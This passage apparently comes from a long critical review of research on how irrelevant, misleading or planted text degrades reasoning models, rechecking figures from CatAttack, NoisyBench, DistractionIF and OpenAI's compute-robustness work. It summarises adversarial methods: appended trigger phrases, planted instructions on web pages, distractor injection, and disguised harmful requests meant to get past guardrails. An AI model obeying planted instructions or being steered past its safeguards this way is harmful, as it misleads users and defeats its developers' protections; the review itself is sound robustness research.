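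| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's text, the question about 175 was the most effective phrase for all the models. This matches R1's row and supports the assumed numbering, but the savings advice did more harm in the distilled model's row.

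For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the March paper reports only how much longer the answers became, not error rates. The evidence that one sentence causes wrong answers therefore comes from two related DeepSeek models.

The normal error rate of 1.5% is also surprisingly low. V3 got 19% of the 2,000 problems wrong at the start of the search, and those problems came from similar sources. R1 is the stronger model, but it would have to be remarkably reliable to miss only 1.5% of a random sample that includes olympiad problems. The team may have kept only problems the models could already solve, or counted only some kinds of wrong answer, but the paper doesn't describe doing either.

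Rajeev and colleagues also compare the nine sources and find a Chinese school-mathematics set the most vulnerable, at 2%, with several others at 0.5%. The rates add up to exactly 8%, the distilled model's combined rate, so they are probably shares of the whole test. If so, four or five failed problems came from the most vulnerable source and one from each of several others, which is too few to rank the sources. The American competition problems (AMC and AIME) produced no failures.

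### The headline figures

The triggers raise the likelihood of a wrong answer from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is a 200% increase. For the distilled model the increase is 183%. The abstract gives a figure of more than 300%, apparently from mistaking a tripling for a 300% increase.

The abstract also gives the cat fact as an example of a sentence that more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. If the numbering above is right, the cat fact had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's errors by about a quarter. The claim is wrong under any other numbering too, because no single phrase more than doubled either model's errors (the highest figure is exactly 2.0).

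News coverage merged the two claims. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that simple phrases such as the one about cats triple the error rates of advanced reasoning models. The threefold increase is in the combined score, and the cat fact contributed least to it.

### Three chances to fail

The combined score has a larger flaw. It counts a problem as failed if the model errs with any of the three phrases, yet it is compared with an ordinary error rate. A model that sometimes errs at random will fail more problems in three attempts than in one, even if the added phrases do nothing.

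Suppose that R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on every problem and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one error in three attempts is then 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%, and the team measured 4.5%. For the distilled model, the same calculation from a normal error rate of 2.83% gives about 8.2%, slightly above the measured 8%. Under these assumptions, chance accounts for the whole combined effect in both models.

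The assumption is too simple, however, because errors cluster. A model gets most problems right nearly every time and is unreliable on a few, which may be hard for it or badly worded. Three invented cases show how much this matters. In each, a model takes a 200-problem test and gets an average of 1.5% of the problems wrong per attempt.

| How the errors are spread | Problems failed in one attempt | Problems failed at least once in three |
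|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 1.5% chance of error | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| The model fails six problems half the time and never fails the rest | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| The model always fails the same three problems | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The more R1's errors cluster on the same problems, the fewer failures extra attempts add, and the more of the 4.5% is due to the phrases. If the failures under the three phrases had been independent, their separate rates would combine to about 6.9%. The combined rate was 4.5%, so the phrases must often have led R1 to fail the same problems. Three attempts at the original problems would therefore probably have produced a failure rate below 4.4%, though we can't tell how far below from the published figures.

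The team could have settled this with data it already had. It ran each original problem ten times to measure the normal error rate. Grouping those runs in threes and counting the problems with at least one error would have given the right comparison for the combined score. The paper describes the baseline only briefly, and the figure could instead be the share of problems that a model failed at least once in the ten runs. In that case the comparison would understate the effect of the phrases. But R1 would then have solved 98.5% of the problems in all ten runs, which is even harder to believe than an average error rate of 1.5%.

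The figures for single phrases are the best evidence that CatAttack works, because they avoid the problem by comparing one attempt with a phrase to one attempt without it. Averaged over the three phrases, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.6 for R1 and 1.5 for the distilled model. For R1, one irrelevant sentence raised the number of wrong answers per hundred problems from 1.5 to about 2.4 on average, and the question about 175 added 1.5.

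Effects of that size are hard to measure with 225 problems, and the paper includes no confidence intervals. With the question about 175 added, a 3% error rate over six runs comes to about 40 wrong answers out of 1,350, compared with about 20 at the normal rate. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the answers were independent, but R1 answered each problem six times, so 40 wrong answers could come from seven problems that it nearly always failed. The result is suggestive, and the 1.7 for the savings advice is a little weaker. The cat fact's 1.24 on the distilled model could easily be noise.

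### Two wrong answers from R1

The published examples show that two failures can relate to the added sentence in very different ways. In one, a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = 86 and *AC* = 97. A circle around *A* with radius 86 crosses side *BC* at *B* and at another point *X*. The lengths *BX* and *CX* are whole numbers, and the task is to find *BC*. The relevant theorem gives *CX* × *BC* = 97² − 86² = 2,013, and the only factor of 2,013 that fits the triangle is 61, so *BC* = 61. R1 found this answer in 2,346 tokens on the original problem.

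With "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" appended to the problem, R1 used 16,420 tokens. Its written solution applied the theorem to the wrong pair of lengths, *CX* and *BX*, and so reached 94. When R1 checked that answer, it found contradictions. It then wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175, and gave 175. The suggestion supplied the final number, but it may not have caused the first mistake, since R1 mentions 175 only after its own solution has failed.

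The other example is a calculus problem about the interval on which a function changes direction. With the savings advice appended, R1 dropped the condition that the interval must lie where the function is defined, which it had applied correctly to the original problem. Its answer grew from 5,602 tokens to 11,291, but the written solution doesn't mention savings, earnings or 20%. The paper leaves out R1's reasoning trace for this problem, so readers can't tell whether the advice caused the error or R1 would sometimes have made it anyway.

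The phrases that did the most harm to R1 each contained something the model could use, either a proposed answer or a percentage. The cat fact contained neither and did not change R1's error rate. The GSM-NoOp clauses, which include numbers and fit the story, lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points. Gema and colleagues similarly found that remarks about philosophy did almost no harm to models that were misled by probabilities and code. The comparison is loose because the papers used different models and problems, but in all three cases sentences that looked usable did more harm than sentences that were merely out of place.

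### Longer answers

Rajeev and colleagues also report that the triggers can make a model write much more even when it still answers correctly, which makes responses slower and more expensive. For each model, they counted how often the response to an altered problem was at least 1.5, 2 or 4 times as long as the response to the original.

| Length compared with the original answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | o3-mini |
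|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as long | 42.2% | 28.0% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| At least 2 times | 32.5% | 16.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| At least 4 times | 15.3% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The paper's introduction summarizes this as length doubling at least 16% of the time, which is true for the two DeepSeek models but not for o1 or o3-mini.

These counts lack a comparison with plain resampling, in which the model answers the same unaltered problem twice. A model's answers to one question vary in length, and the natural overthinking design relies on this variation. Even if the phrases had no effect, some second answers would be twice as long as the first and about as many would be half as long, but the team's table counts only the longer answers.

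o1's longer answers could be almost entirely random variation if the lengths of its answers to a given question typically vary by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction (a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4). By a rough calculation, when a model with that much variation answers the same question twice, the second answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the first in 24% of cases, at least twice as long in 11%, and at least four times as long in 0.7%. The figures for o1 are 26.4%, 9.9% and 1.3%.

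The distilled model's longer answers are harder to explain by chance. The model's answers would typically have to vary in length by a factor of about 2.6 for 15% of them to reach four times the length by chance. The phrases therefore probably did lengthen some of its answers, but better-controlled experiments are needed to show whether distractors lengthen thinking in general.

### The conference version

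The team presented a later version of the work at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025. That version reports results on 1,000 GSM8K problems and finds that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* (2025), a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for developing AI models. SafetyNews also gives the 700% figure and names DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models tested, but neither account identifies which model reached 700%.

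The larger test is better than one with only 225 problems. The default settings in the team's public code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, match the larger test, with 1,000 GSM8K problems and six runs per phrase. The code's main score is the factor by which the error rate rises, as in the March paper.

A 700% increase in failures is hard to interpret without the starting failure rate. GSM8K is easy for strong models, and one that normally fails 2 of the 1,000 problems needs only 14 more failures to reach that increase. GPT-4o failed 4.8% of GSM8K in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test, so the same increase would mean about 336 more failures. If the 700% comes from the earlier confusion between multipliers and increases, failures rose to seven times the starting number instead of eight. The score may also combine several phrases again, which would give the model several chances to fail each problem.

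DeepSeek V3's results need particular caution because the team chose the phrases by looking for cases where V3 failed. A high figure for V3 would partly reflect that choice.

Weights & Biases reports that error rates also rose in instruction-following models such as Mistral and Phi-4. The weakness is therefore not limited to reasoning-trained models, despite the paper's title. The two summaries don't give the figures needed to tell whether reasoning-trained models are affected more or less than others.

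The team also tried instructing models to ignore unrelated statements, which reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Further training on examples with triggers made some models more robust, but phrases absent from the training data still caused failures. A model can apparently learn to disregard particular sentences without learning to recognize irrelevance in general.

### Tests on newer models

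No one seems to have published a repeat of CatAttack on the flagship models of 2026. The closest evidence is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which rebuilt the GSM-NoOp test in March 2026 for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its set of clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems, following the three examples in the original paper.

With all 945 clauses included, accuracy fell by about as much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had found. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and classed only 117 (12%) as truly irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount for buying 50 or more items when the order is for fewer. One rejected clause says that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later ruled two-pointers, which could change the total. On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses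 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because the model had not changed between the original test and the re-run. The re-run used the August 2024 version, which also showed no clear loss on the filtered problems, so the improvement comes from the choice of clauses. The re-run's explanation for the original drop is that the models guessed reasonably, because a questioner who mentions a few small apricots probably wants the solver to do something about them.

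That argument works for the basketball clause, but less well for Oliver's kiwis, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi and the question is how many he has. The filter may also have removed the most effective distractors along with the unfair ones, since a clause that tempts a solver into using it will often look relevant to the model doing the sorting. The boundary is uncertain, because when Opus did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the clauses, and the two models agreed only modestly more than chance. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

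The re-run also can't rule out an effect as small as CatAttack's, where the most harmful single phrase raised R1's error rate by only 1.5 points. With 117 problems, even a loss of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

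## The view that ordinary clutter in documents and chats defeats reasoning models

CatAttack added one sentence to a problem, but models in everyday use often face far more irrelevant text. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois Chicago published NoisyBench, a test of such conditions. They reported performance drops of up to 80%, which they called catastrophic.

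Their results support a milder conclusion about ordinary clutter. Most of the largest losses come from text that someone chose or wrote because it resembles the question, and the 80% figure depends on an unusual way of averaging.

### Eleven datasets and four conditions

NoisyBench takes its questions from eleven existing datasets, which cover reasoning, alignment, tool use and answering from retrieved documents. In the clean condition, the model gets the question without a distractor. The other conditions put random documents, random chats or a hard negative before the question. Each condition has 2,766 questions. The team tested seven reasoning-trained models, setting the effort level to high for those that had one.

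The team randomly sampled 100 documents or 20 chat histories as clutter for each question, and most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens. In one example, the model reads a story request in Indonesian, instructions in French for translating a recipe, and a description of a salad in Portuguese before it has to answer a question about a lawyer and a bartender.

Some of the hard negatives were already in the three retrieval datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. It was told to write long passages that echo the question's details and raise "plausible confusion" without changing the correct answer.

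Here are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models on clean questions:

| Dataset | What it tests | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Questions with conflicting search results | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Combining facts from several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that need several steps | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
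| BBEH-Mini | Logical reasoning | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-Awareness | Questionnaire for the model | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival-Instinct | Questionnaire for the model | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
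| TauBench Retail | Customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench Airline | Customer service with tools | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

By the team's average, the model's score fell by 9% with random documents, 19.6% with random chats and 38.3% with hard negatives, but the drops varied widely by dataset. Random text barely changed scores on the three retrieval datasets, while random chats nearly halved the retail score. Hard negatives cut the MultihopRAG score from 84 to 33 but lowered the AIME25 score by only 4.5 points, little more than one of its 30 problems is worth.

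The distractors for AIME25 are noticeably shorter than those for the other datasets, so the small loss in accuracy on AIME25 doesn't show that mathematics is especially safe from distraction.

### Retrieval scores that don't agree

The collapse on MultihopRAG is the most worrying result for anyone building a search tool, but it didn't happen to every model. Four other models also scored between 26 and 31 with hard negatives, while DeepSeek R1 lost only about 7 points (70.0 to 63.3) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5 (77.0 to 72.4).

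The order reverses on SealQA, where hard negatives barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered R1's score from 60.4 to 41.4 and gpt-oss-120b's from 60.4 to 37.6. Misleading documents may therefore lower a model's score on one dataset and barely change it on another.

Some of the difference may come from the test setup. In the main table, Qwen3-30B scores 28 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives. A second table reports training experiments, and its untrained baseline, which the appendix identifies as the same model, scores 61 in the same condition. If the second figure is right, hard negatives lowered this model's score by only 4 points from its clean score of 65.

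*SealQA* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that advanced reasoning models can be highly vulnerable to noisy search results, and that more test-time compute did not reliably help OpenAI's o-series models or GPT-5. However, its questions target conflicting and ambiguous search results, which are harder to handle than documents on another subject.

### Where the 80% comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest fall, 80.6%, under hard negatives. It is a small distilled model and had the lowest clean average of the seven. The abstract nevertheless attributes the fall to "state-of-the-art models". In the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Lee and colleagues changed "Reasoning Models" in the title to "Test-Time Reasoning" but kept the 80% figure.

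The figure also depends on the harmonic mean, which the team used to average the eleven scores. An ordinary mean adds the scores and divides by their number. A harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*xₙ*)

A score close to zero has a large reciprocal, so it can greatly lower the harmonic mean. Scores of 80 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 40.5 but a harmonic mean of about 2.

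With hard negatives, the distilled model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the harmonic mean of its eleven scores fell from 32.4 to 6.3, or 81%. A harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, so very low scores affect it most. The retail score accounts for 72% of the sum of those reciprocals. If it had been 1.6, the harmonic mean would have fallen by about 70%. The ordinary mean fell from about 48 to 27, or 45%.

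The next table sets the published falls beside the fall in the ordinary mean for hard negatives.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
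| Qwen3-30B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Random text is the closest match to ordinary clutter. It lowers the ordinary mean score by 8% to 25% when added as documents and by 13% to 23% when added as chats. These losses are substantial, but the models still scored at least three-quarters as high as they did without the added text.

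The scoring rules make the retail tasks even more influential. For most datasets, the team counted a question as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct, with eight attempts where the original benchmark set no number. For TauBench, every attempt had to succeed, so the harmonic mean gives the most weight to the tasks with the strictest rule.

In TauBench, a language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what to ask for. The published example of a hard negative is a long passage about frequent-flyer perks attached to those instructions. If the simulated customer read this passage, some of the failures may have occurred because the customer was confused, rather than the agent.

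### Hard negatives that may change the answer

It is hard to guarantee that a distractor added to a BBQ question won't change the correct answer. The dataset contains questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a lawyer or a bartender did well in high school, and in the published examples the correct response is that there isn't enough information. Any added detail about the people might supply the missing information.

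In one published failure that seems to show this happening, the model drew a weak inference, but from evidence about the right person. Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar have refused to sign a school permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. With no distractor, the model answered that it couldn't tell. With a hard negative, it chose Noor, citing in its reasoning a passage in which she listens to her husband and accepts his view.

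The prompt may have encouraged this. In its reasoning on the clean version, the model described its instructions as saying that each document "advocates for one specific option", then noted that it had no documents. If that description is accurate, the prompt presented the distractors as arguments to weigh.

The quality check was also poorly suited to long passages. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to reject distractors that altered the question or gave away the answer, which removed 2.7% of the dataset. But the prompts for this check describe a distractor as an "incorrect option", and one has the model check whether the distractor is a date when the right answer is a date. These tests make sense for the wrong choices in a multiple-choice exam.

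R1's score on BBQ fell from 93.0 to 33.7 with hard negatives. If R1 had eight attempts per question and needed only one correct answer, random guessing among three options would have scored about 96%. In that case, R1 got all eight attempts wrong on about two-thirds of the questions, which looks more like following the passage than losing track of the question.

Planted instructions can do still more damage, though obeying them is a different failure from being misled by clutter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, hid unrelated tasks in prompts along with instructions to carry them out. R1's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 89.2% to under 1%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's fell from 99% to between 85% and 90%. Simple arithmetic tasks distracted the models about as much as competition problems did.

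### Random text and alignment

Lee and colleagues claim that random distractors alone can get past a model's guardrails and cause misalignment. They cite drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for R1, but both of the lower scores come from the hard-negative rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 with random documents and 84 with random chats, while R1 scored 87 and 85.

Other results give the claim some support. Random chats cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the Survival-Instinct questionnaire from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents cut gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. Random documents also cut Qwen3-4B's score on BBQ from 82 to 54. In the example about the lawyer and the bartender, the model guessed the lawyer from a stereotype, and its reasoning never mentioned the documents. The clutter seems to have made the model less careful without supplying any content for its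 answer.

The team tested guardrails more directly than a questionnaire can, by giving four models harmful requests disguised to get past their training. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38% of these requests without distractors, 49% with random documents and 43% with random chats. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 82% to 76% with documents and 80% with chats. Random text raised refusals in five of the eight comparisons. The models did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the extra refusals weren't due to general caution.

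### Length and resemblance

NoisyBench's random conditions add thousands of tokens as well as irrelevant content, and a model might do worse with any prompt of that length. The benchmark has no condition with harmless filler of the same length, so the main results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of irrelevant content.

In one useful control, the team mixed different kinds of distractor while holding their total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single kind, so content matters in addition to length. The team also found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question, but that analysis pools random text with hard negatives. The most similar group probably contains mainly hard negatives, so the trend may largely repeat the difference between conditions.

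Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models handled clutter better up to a point. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion models performed almost identically. Lee and colleagues got better results from training that rewards a model for picking out the useful information in its prompt.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a search engine, and uses the results to decide its next step. Lee and colleagues gave their models a retriever and a calculator through smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. The agents beat the plain models on clean questions but did worse in all three noisy conditions.

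Tools help on clean prompts because a calculator prevents arithmetic slips and a retriever can find missing facts. On noisy prompts, repeated tool use can carry an error into later steps. Suppose an agent has to find out when a bridge opened, and its prompt contains a document about a different bridge. A model without tools might misread the document once, but an agent might search for the wrong bridge, receive several more documents about it, and treat them as confirmation.

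Lee and colleagues divide this pattern into three parts: agents trust tool outputs too readily, carry mistaken guesses from one step into the next, and call tools again based on contaminated text. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test the parts separately. Testing an agent with the same tools and a rule for discarding irrelevant results would help show which part matters.

A larger study, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that clutter is not the main danger for agents. It tested 24 models on customer-service and search tasks with awkward users or unreliable tools, and performance fell by an average of 20.8%. Among the tool problems, outright failures did the most damage and excess irrelevant content did comparatively little, probably because an agent can skip surplus text but can't recover a fact that its only source failed to return.

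### The missing comparison

NoisyBench's main table contains only reasoning-trained models. Lee and colleagues chose them because such models now dominate practical use, and they acknowledge not testing models without that training. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning training changes how harmful clutter is. They do report that longer answers were less accurate when hard negatives were present, but that comparison is between answers from the same model.

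AgentNoiseBench includes models with thinking switched on and off. Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are mostly less robust because they reason about what the noise means, but their detailed results are more mixed. On customer-service tasks with unreliable tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 48% without thinking and from 73% to 57% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell to 31% with or without thinking.

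When tools were unreliable, Qwen3-Max's task completion rate fell from 57% to 34% without thinking and from 87% to 56% with it. The drop was larger with thinking in percentage points (31 against 23), but slightly smaller as a share of the tasks it had completed with reliable tools (36% against 40%). It completed far more tasks with thinking on, even when the tools were unreliable.

Those tests combine irrelevant text with failures and false information. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated irrelevant text from misleading text in *Thinking in a Crowd*. They added passages of about 35 tokens to 6,828 school science and language questions. For a question about whether a sentence is a paradox, an irrelevant passage correctly defines hyperbole, while a misleading one says that a paradox is a kind of exaggeration. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with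 or without thinking. The ranges cover two passages of each type.

| Added passage | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Irrelevant | 85.5% | 94.7% |
| Misleading | 74.3–76.2% | 77.3–79.9% |

Irrelevant passages lowered the model's accuracy by about 1 point without thinking and 1.5 points with it. Misleading passages lowered it by 10 to 12 points without thinking and 16 to 19 with it, so thinking increased the loss from misleading passages much more. Even with misleading passages, the model was still more accurate with thinking on. The other model that Zhao and colleagues tested, Hunyuan-7B, showed a similar pattern, except that two misleading passages made it slightly less accurate with thinking than without.

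The small effect of irrelevant passages is hard to generalize to a prompt with 12,000 tokens of other people's conversations. But it suggests that hard negatives and plain clutter need separate tests, because a reasoning model can handle one well and still be badly misled by the other.

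## The view that more thinking protects against irrelevant text

Thinking might make a model better at ignoring irrelevant text. A model that reasons before answering can write down that a passage is irrelevant, solve the problem without it, and check that the answer uses nothing from it, whereas a model that answers immediately has to separate the question from the irrelevant text while producing the answer.

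*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a reasoning trace in which this happens. The question was 66 × 53, and the prompt also contained a passage stating that the answer was 42. Markers enclosed the passage, and an instruction at the top told the model to ignore anything between them. The model considered answering 42, noted that the passage was inside the markers, and worked out the correct answer, 3,498. It wavered much as Opus 4 did over the two games, but here it could resolve its doubt by applying a rule in the prompt.

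### Ignoring a marked passage

In a paper posted in January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini on addition, multiplication and MATH, a collection of competition problems. The marked passage in each prompt was meant to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer.

The researchers counted a failure only when the model gave the intended wrong answer. This makes the cause of a failure unusually clear, because a model adding 74 and 98 will almost never get 42 or 1,204 by accident, whereas CatAttack's error rates include ordinary mistakes. But the researchers' count leaves out any other wrong answers the passage may have caused.

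Stronger passages misled the models more often, but at any given strength, the failure rate fell toward zero as the models used more compute for reasoning. This held for all three kinds of problem and all three wrong answers, and the results were similar for both models. The team had not trained the models to resist these passages, so the protection came from the same extra thinking that improves answers in general.

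In another test, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that also contained planted instructions to reply with an unrelated word. More thinking again reduced the failure rate to zero in most settings. This test is closer to everyday use because the model needed the page to answer the question. However, an instruction to reply with an unrelated word is easier to recognize as out of place than a probability in a counting question.

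### Where more compute did not help

Failures sometimes rose before they fell as compute increased. A passage meant to make the model give 7 times the correct answer never worked at very low compute, worked more often as compute rose, and then almost never worked as compute rose further. The researchers think the model at first lacked the compute to solve the problem and then multiply, as the passage required. Someone who tested only small budgets would have concluded that more thinking makes distraction worse.

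Extra thinking also helped little on some tasks with unclear rules. In these tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mostly to loopholes in the rules. Extra thinking helped unevenly when forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest of five compute levels and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three in between.

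A third exception is that some inputs made the model think less, which made it easier to mislead. These inputs worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview.

The last exception concerns traces that ran far past the usual length for the task, in which the researchers describe the model as trapped in unproductive loops. At every requested compute level except the lowest, the passage distracted the model more often in the longest 5% of traces than in those of median length. Asking for more thinking still helped on average. The researchers compared traces from different problems, so the longest ones may have come from harder problems or more confusing passages.

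### Marked and unmarked text

Unlike the counting questions about fruit, the arithmetic prompts specify which text to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely to a manipulated prompt: it can separate the prompt into parts, a rule exists for handling those parts, the model knows the rule, and it applies the rule to the case at hand. Their experiments show that more thinking helps a model apply the rule, but don't establish whether it helps with the other three requirements.

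In the arithmetic test, the prompt handles the first three by separating the parts with markers and putting the rule at the top. In a question about an apple, an orange and a 61% probability, the model has to determine without such help whether the probability matters, and more thinking gives it more chances to get this wrong.

Marking also changes what happens when a model reconsiders. With the earlier invented rates of 2% for dropping a correct answer and 10% for recovering from a wrong one, accuracy settled at 83%. If a clear rule cut the rate of dropping correct answers to 0.2%, accuracy would settle at 98%. Rechecking could therefore be harmful on the counting questions but harmless on the marked arithmetic.

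Marking the irrelevant text may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the counting questions with unmarked probability statements, so OpenAI's models may resist some distractors for other reasons. Longer thinking also had no clear effect on GSM-IC, where the irrelevant sentences are unmarked but simple. A direct test, which no one seems to have published, would put Gema and colleagues' riddles and code between markers, tell the model to ignore the marked text, and repeat the experiment at each thinking budget.

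Telling a model which question to answer, rather than which text to ignore, only partly protects it from distraction. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open-weight models several problems at once and told them which one to answer. Moderate numbers of extra problems did little harm to performance on math word problems or questions about chains of events. They did more harm on analogy puzzles, where the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples and every extra puzzle suggests a rival rule. Extra math problems also did more harm when they shared the target problem's topic but needed a different operation. The researchers did not vary the amount of thinking.

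A prompt can also help by giving the model something to check a passage against. In their experiment with short added passages, Zhao and colleagues sometimes paired a misleading passage with a correct one. The table shows accuracy for one such pair.

| Model | Misleading passage only | Misleading and correct passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 76.2% | 85.8% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 79.9% | 93.0% | 13.1 |
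| Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | 69.7% | 74.4% | 4.7 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking on | 71.2% | 83.3% | 12.1 |

Both models gained more from the correct passage when thinking was on, as we would expect if they used the thinking to compare the passages. Thinking seems to protect most when the prompt contains the information needed to decide what to believe.

Irrelevant text could reduce the model's thinking even when it is clearly labeled. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), subtitled "How Context Silently Shortens LLM Reasoning", put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a problem, between lines labeling them as old data. If such text shortens the reasoning trace even when the model can easily recognize it as irrelevant, the model loses some of the thinking that is supposed to protect it from distraction.

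### Remarks left in a document

Ordinary documents fall between these two cases. A user may make clear which text is the document and which is the request, but nobody marks the stray comments inside the document. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DistractionIF, a benchmark for this situation.

Each item has one task, such as translating a text, polishing it or converting it to a table. The text contains three remarks that look like instructions but aren't addressed to the model. One task is to extract names, places, times and events from an email about a server failure. In the email, one colleague wants lines of no more than 15 characters for a mobile display, another wants any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants a numbered list for a slide. The model should extract the details without acting on any of these remarks.

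A model passes an item only if it meets five criteria: it does the task correctly, ignores each of the three remarks, and keeps the right format. In the benchmark, the task and text may share one message, the text may come a turn before the task, or the task may be in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items, reference answers and criteria, and GPT-4o graded the responses. The researchers checked all the criteria by hand and corrected the roughly 2% that didn't match their items. They also checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgments for each of several models and found few errors.

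With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models scored much lower than smaller ones, with the average falling from 65.97 at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6 at 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that a small model processes the whole text as material, while a large one parses its structure and responds to a stray note as if it were a request.

The benchmark has no version of the items without the remarks, so its scores don't measure distraction alone. In the email example, a model that always puts extracted details in a numbered list would fail even if the manager's comment had no effect on it. Larger models should be better at the tasks themselves, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the decline. A stronger tendency to add lists and headings could explain some of it.

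### Size, architecture or training

The effect of thinking differed between Qwen3 models with dense and mixture-of-experts architectures. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many smaller "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The second number in such a model's name is the number of parameters it uses per token, so 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion per token.

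| Qwen3 models | Parameters used per token | Effect of thinking on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models up to about 32 billion | All | Lowers it |
| 30B-A3B | About 3 billion | Raises it |
| 80B-A3B | About 3 billion | Raises it |
| 235B-A22B | About 22 billion | Raises it |

Su and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only when a model is large enough and has the right architecture. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and architecture, because there are no dense models to match the largest mixture-of-experts ones.

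Thinking helped the smallest mixture-of-experts model but hurt the 32-billion-parameter dense model, even though the first has nearly as many parameters in total. Total size alone therefore can't explain the difference. The number of parameters in use can't either, since thinking hurt dense models both below and above 3 billion parameters.

Architecture may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't test how routing tokens to experts would help a model ignore a remark. Training is just as plausible an explanation, because developers often train models in the same family differently and the comparison doesn't control for this. The models' scores without thinking could also matter. The 235-billion-parameter model scored only 37.6, which left a lot of room to improve, while the smallest dense model started with a higher score that could fall further.

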